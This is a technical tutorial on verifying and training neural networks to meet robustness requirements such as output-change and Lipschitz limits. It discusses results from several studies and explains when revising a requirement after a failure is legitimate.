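If the verifier returned a pair of inputs, the engineer should first run the deployed program on both, with the preprocessing and number format it uses in service. Both inputs must lie in the domain and be at most ε apart in physical units. If the outputs differ by δ or less, the pair is not a counterexample, but the requirement is still unproved, so the network has not passed.

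If the counterexample is real, the next step is to find out how much the correct output changes between the two inputs. A formula or simulation can give this, and for images, a few people can say whether they would label the two differently. For example, the inputs 0.16 and 0.08 from the last section have outputs that differ by 0.32 when δ is 0.3. Suppose the task allows the network an error of at most 0.02.

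| Change in the correct output | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | The network exaggerates the change, and retraining may help |
| 0.32 | An accurate network can pass, but only by using part of its error allowance to flatten the output |
| 0.36 | No network this accurate can pass, so the requirement or the sensor has to change |

In the last row, two outputs that are each wrong by 0.02 in the direction that brings them closer together still differ by 0.32, which is the lower end of the tolerance window for a single pair.

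If the result is undecided, the engineer should try to complete the proof before changing the network. The engineer can allow more time, use a slower verifier with tighter bounds, or divide the domain into smaller regions. When both inputs vary, neighbouring regions have to overlap by ε. Cutting the small network's domain at 0 would leave out pairs such as −0.05 and 0.05, but if the regions run from −1 to 0.1 and from 0 to 1, every pair at most 0.1 apart lies within one of them. On a convex domain, a proof for ε/2 and δ/2 also proves the original limit, because the midpoint between two inputs is in the domain and the output changes by at most δ/2 over each half.

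Describing the disturbance more exactly can help even more. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that send images by radio. An encoder turns the image into a list of radio symbols, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy symbols that arrive. Errors in correcting for the radio channel rotate all the symbols by the same unknown angle. A verifier that gives each symbol its own range also considers impossible inputs, in which the symbols rotate by different angles. For angles of up to 10 degrees, this method certified 19 of 350 cases. Treating the angle as one shared input certified 192 with the same decoder.

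### Training with a penalty for violations

Ordinary training minimises a penalty for wrong answers. Constraint-based training adds a penalty for breaking the requirement:

α · (penalty for wrong answers) + β · (penalty for violations)

For an output-change limit around a training example x̂, DL2 uses the violation penalty

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)

At each training step, PGD searches within ε of x̂ for the input x that makes this number largest. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the number.

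The result depends on the two weights, α and β. Take the ramp network ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1), and let training choose the slope k. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the largest violation penalty is 0.1k − 0.3 when k is between 3 and 10, and 0 when k is smaller. Suppose the data come from a ramp with slope 4 and the penalty for wrong answers is (4 − k)². With α = 1, the total is lowest at

k = 4 − 0.05β

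as long as this is at least 3. With β = 0.2, training stops at k = 3.99 and the network still fails. It takes β = 20 to bring k down to 3.

Casadio and colleagues tested this kind of training in experiments presented in 2022. They used small networks with 30 ReLUs and ten output scores, each limited to between −100 and 100. Some networks classified greyscale pictures of clothing, and the others classified German traffic signs. They set ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10 in the ∞-norm, with α = 1 and β = 0.2. They used Marabou to check 200 test images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of images around which each requirement held.

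| Images and requirement | Ordinary training | Trained for a probability threshold | Trained for the output-change limit | Trained for the Lipschitz limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, label robustness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing, output-change limit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100 |
| Clothing, Lipschitz limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs, label robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Signs, output-change limit | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
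| Signs, Lipschitz limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger requirement makes a weaker one easier to prove. The limits they chose may explain much of this result. At a distance of 0.1, a Lipschitz limit of 10 allows the scores to change by at most 1, while the output-change limit, δ, allowed 10. The Lipschitz networks were therefore trained for a limit ten times stricter than the output-change limit they met. Training another network with δ = 1 would show whether the form of the limit matters or only its strictness.

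### What has changed since 2022

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) balanced the two penalties automatically and used a stronger attack. They trained networks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 in the ∞-norm. Besides DL2, they tried a penalty based on fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

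| Result | Ordinary training | Trained with DL2 | Trained with fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 86.3% |
| Random points that meet the limit | 85.6% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Attacked points that meet the limit | 0.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

These figures come from sampling and attacks, which can miss counterexamples that a proof would have to rule out. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) used Marabou to check networks trained with several kinds of penalty, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. For label robustness on handwritten digits at ε = 0.2, networks trained with one fuzzy logic survived the attack on 94.7% of images. Marabou proved the requirement for none of the images and left only 0.4% undecided, so nearly every image that survived the attack had a counterexample.

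This is probably because the attack follows the slope of the penalty. Fuzzy logics and DL2 give a penalty of 0 wherever the condition holds, so the slope there is also 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. The 2026 study proposes a logic whose penalties continue below 0. On the same digits, it raised the proved share from 10.4% with DL2 to 46.0%, although results varied widely between training runs and 30.0% of cases remained undecided. Accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training.

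A simpler test in the study required only that the correct class score above a threshold, at ε = 0.1. The proved share rose from 24.2% with DL2 to 93.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The same idea might help with an output-change limit, which is also a single comparison, but none of the experiments included one. Removing the floor at 0 has a risk here, because the penalty then rewards a flatter output even after the network meets the limit. In the ramp example, the slope k = 4 − 0.05β would keep falling below 3 and reach 0 at β = 80.

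### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

An engineer can also choose an architecture that cannot break the limit. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. Multiplying its output by 3 gives a network that meets L = 3, and therefore the limit ε = 0.1, δ = 0.3, for every pair of inputs. There is no need to search for counterexamples with a verifier, as long as the layer bounds are correct and rounding is negligible.

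Designers mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality during training, though they usually end up only close to it, so there is no strict guarantee.
- A formula can turn any set of numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For instance, one freely chosen angle determines a rotation in two dimensions, so training can adjust the angle and always get a valid matrix.
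- The training program can move the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A known Lipschitz constant L is useful for a classifier only if the gaps between its logits are large enough. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (GloRo) trains for this by adding a "not robust here" class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2.0 and its closest rival 1.2, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5 in the 2-norm. A safe label then needs a gap of about 0.71, so the extra class gets a logit of 1.2 + 0.71 = 1.91. The correct class still has the highest logit, but its probability falls from 69% to 42%. Ordinary training penalises this lower probability, which pushes the network to widen the gap or reduce L. If L were 2, the extra class would have the highest logit, at 2.61.

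*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this kind so far. Training updates the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices, and the network combines neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its features one position horizontally or vertically. For each dataset, the table gives the percentage of test images that the largest network classified correctly, and the percentage for which it was also guaranteed to keep that label within the given radius. The radii are in the 2-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

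| Dataset | Parameters | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | Not reported | Not reported |

The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images. For comparison, BRONet, a 2025 design that also trained on such images, reached 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.3% certified accuracy at the smallest radius.

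These radii are small. If a change of 36/255 is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by about 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. The usual attack radius of 8/255 in the ∞-norm allows every number to change about twelve times as much. A certified accuracy of 81.7% is therefore little evidence of how accurate the network would be against that attack.

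### When the output is an image

Le and colleagues' radio decoder outputs an image, so it has no score gap to widen. They instead trained it with a version of GloRo that penalises the Lipschitz constant directly. Twenty further rounds of training reduced the bound on the largest decoder's constant from 215.6 to 25.5.

The verifier bounded the average pixel difference between the original image and its reconstruction. Before the extra training, the largest decoder's bound was above 1 at every noise level, which is useless because pixels run from 0 to 1. Afterwards, it was 0.85 at the highest noise level and 0.08 at the lowest. The training also lowered that decoder's image quality by 2.01 decibels, which means about 59% more squared error. The smallest decoder lost 0.72 decibels, but its bound at the lowest noise level stayed at about 0.10, so the training made its images worse without improving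 the guarantee at that level.

Le and colleagues then sent ten images 30 times each between two real radios. The largest error was 0.082, and the largest certified bound was 0.128. The certificate covers only noise within a chosen range for each number the decoder receives. Their example range, three standard deviations, contains 99.7% of the noise in any one number. The largest decoder receives 512 numbers, so if the noise in each is independent, all of them stay within the range in only about a quarter of transmissions. Successful tests outside the range are encouraging, but the certificate does not cover them.

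### How much accuracy a limit has to cost

If the correct function itself breaks the limit, any network that meets the limit must be wrong somewhere. Suppose the small network's ramp, with its slope of 4, is the correct function. Its output changes by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1, so any network that meets δ = 0.3 must be wrong by at least 0.05 somewhere. A Lipschitz limit of L = 3 forces a larger error. The correct output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.25, but the limit allows a rise of only 0.75, so the error must reach at least 0.125 somewhere. A limit of δ = 0.4 or L = 4 can be met without any error.

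Restricting the architecture doesn't have to make this drawback worse. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks can approximate any single-output function with a given Lipschitz limit, while meeting the same limit, if they sort their units' values instead of applying ReLUs. Whether this extends to functions with several outputs is still unknown.

Loose bounds can add a cost, because training that limits the calculated bound also rules out networks whose true constant is acceptable. The small network's layer norms multiply to 8, twice its true constant. But the same function has another form:

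f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(4x))

Here the layers have constants of 4, 1 and 1, so their product is exactly 4. Training with a cap of 4 on the product would rule out the first form but allow the second, although the two give identical outputs.

The training method also matters, even when the requirement stays the same. In the 2025 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, networks trained with DL2 and with fuzzy logic survived the attack almost equally often, but the network trained with fuzzy logic was 10.7 percentage points less accurate. More training data also helps. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training of one CIFAR-10 network with 256 million parameters, its accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

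There is also evidence that training for a larger radius still lowers ordinary accuracy, despite better training methods. On ImageNet, the network that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 36/255 was 57.0% accurate, while the one they trained for a radius of 1 was 41.0% accurate. They could certify only 22.4% of images at the larger radius. Making a network larger without more data can also reduce its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

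Much of the drop in accuracy that now comes with robustness therefore seems to be due to the training methods. For photographs, nobody can say how much of the drop would remain with perfect training, because the minimum depends on the correct answers for all the images between the examples. The separation between classes in datasets such as CIFAR-10 suggests that this minimum is small at the usual perturbation radii, but only for the images in the dataset.

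### Why accuracy needs its own requirement

A network that returns the same output for every input meets every output-change limit, so a verifier would find no violation. Its violation penalty is also 0, so constraint-based training would not correct it.

The same weakness lets a developer make any network with a bounded output pass by shrinking its range. For example, replacing the small network's output f(x) with

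0.125 + 0.75·f(x)

reduces the largest change from 0.4 to 0.3. The new network passes at δ = 0.3, but it can no longer return anything below 0.125 or above 0.875. If f was correct, the new outputs are wrong by up to 0.125.

Also requiring an error of at most 0.1 would reject this network, but other networks could still pass. For example, a network can return 0.1 up to x = 0, rise with slopes of 4, 2, 4, 2 and 4 over five successive intervals of width 0.05, and return 0.9 from there on. Its output changes by at most 0.3 over any distance of 0.1, and its error is never more than 0.1.

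Comparing a network's error with that of the best constant output shows how usefully the network still responds to its inputs. In their 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues also trained a drone controller whose output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. Training it with fuzzy logic to meet a Lipschitz limit of 0.3 raised the share of attacked points that met the limit from 0% to 93.75%, but it also raised the controller's typical error from 0.00036 to 0.0022. If the correct outputs were spread evenly over the range, a controller that always returned the midpoint would have a typical error of about 0.0035. The controller trained with fuzzy logic would then have an error almost two-thirds as large.

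Certified accuracy already includes this protection, because it counts only correct labels. A constant classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at every radius, since the test set has ten equally common classes. Measuring the error against the original image, as Le and colleagues do, also helps, but only if the threshold is strict. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.25, on average, of any image whose pixels all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Le and colleagues counted certified cases at thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40, so a decoder that ignored the radio signal and always output this grey image could pass for such images.

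### Changing the requirement

Changing ε, δ or the domain after a failure is legitimate if the engineer has learned something about the task that would justify the same change even if the network had passed.

| Change | Legitimate reason | Fitting the requirement to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller ε | New measurements put the radar's worst error at 0.6 metres instead of 1 metre | 0.6 metres is the largest ε that the verifier could prove |
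| Larger δ | Tests show that the car can tolerate a larger error in acceleration | The largest change found was 0.32, so δ becomes 0.33 |
| Smaller domain | The radar cannot report distances above 200 metres | All the counterexamples were above 150 metres |

New information can also make a requirement stricter. If the measurements had shown a radar error of 1.2 metres, ε would have to rise, even for a network that had already passed at 1 metre. The largest ε for which a verifier can prove the property is still worth publishing as a fact about the network, as long as nobody presents it as the task's requirement.

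An engineer may exclude inputs even if they can occur, provided the system detects them and has a safe alternative. The detector receives only the measured input, which can be up to ε away from the true one. Suppose the domain shrinks to the range from 0.3 to 1, with ε = 0.1. The system should accept only readings from 0.4 to 0.9, so that the true value is certain to lie in the domain. The small network returns 1 throughout the new domain and would pass for every δ, but only because this domain leaves out the whole ramp. After shrinking a domain, the engineer should check what share of normal operation it still covers and repeat the accuracy test on that part.

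Operating conditions can also change after approval. The certificate for the radio decoder holds only for the noise and rotation that Le and colleagues measured on their link. If those conditions change, the receiver needs a new certificate, which takes well under a second to compute. Recomputing it with the same error threshold is a legitimate change of domain. Raising the threshold whenever reception gets worse would adjust the requirement to fit the network's performance.

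For any revision, the engineer should record the old and new values, the evidence for the change, and the failed pair. They should then repeat the whole check, because a proof for the old weights or the old domain may not apply to the new ones. The old counterexample is a quick first test, but passing it proves little, since training may have fixed that pair without fixing similar ones. The engineer should also measure accuracy on new test examples, because a team that repeatedly retrains against the same ones will gradually fit the network to them.
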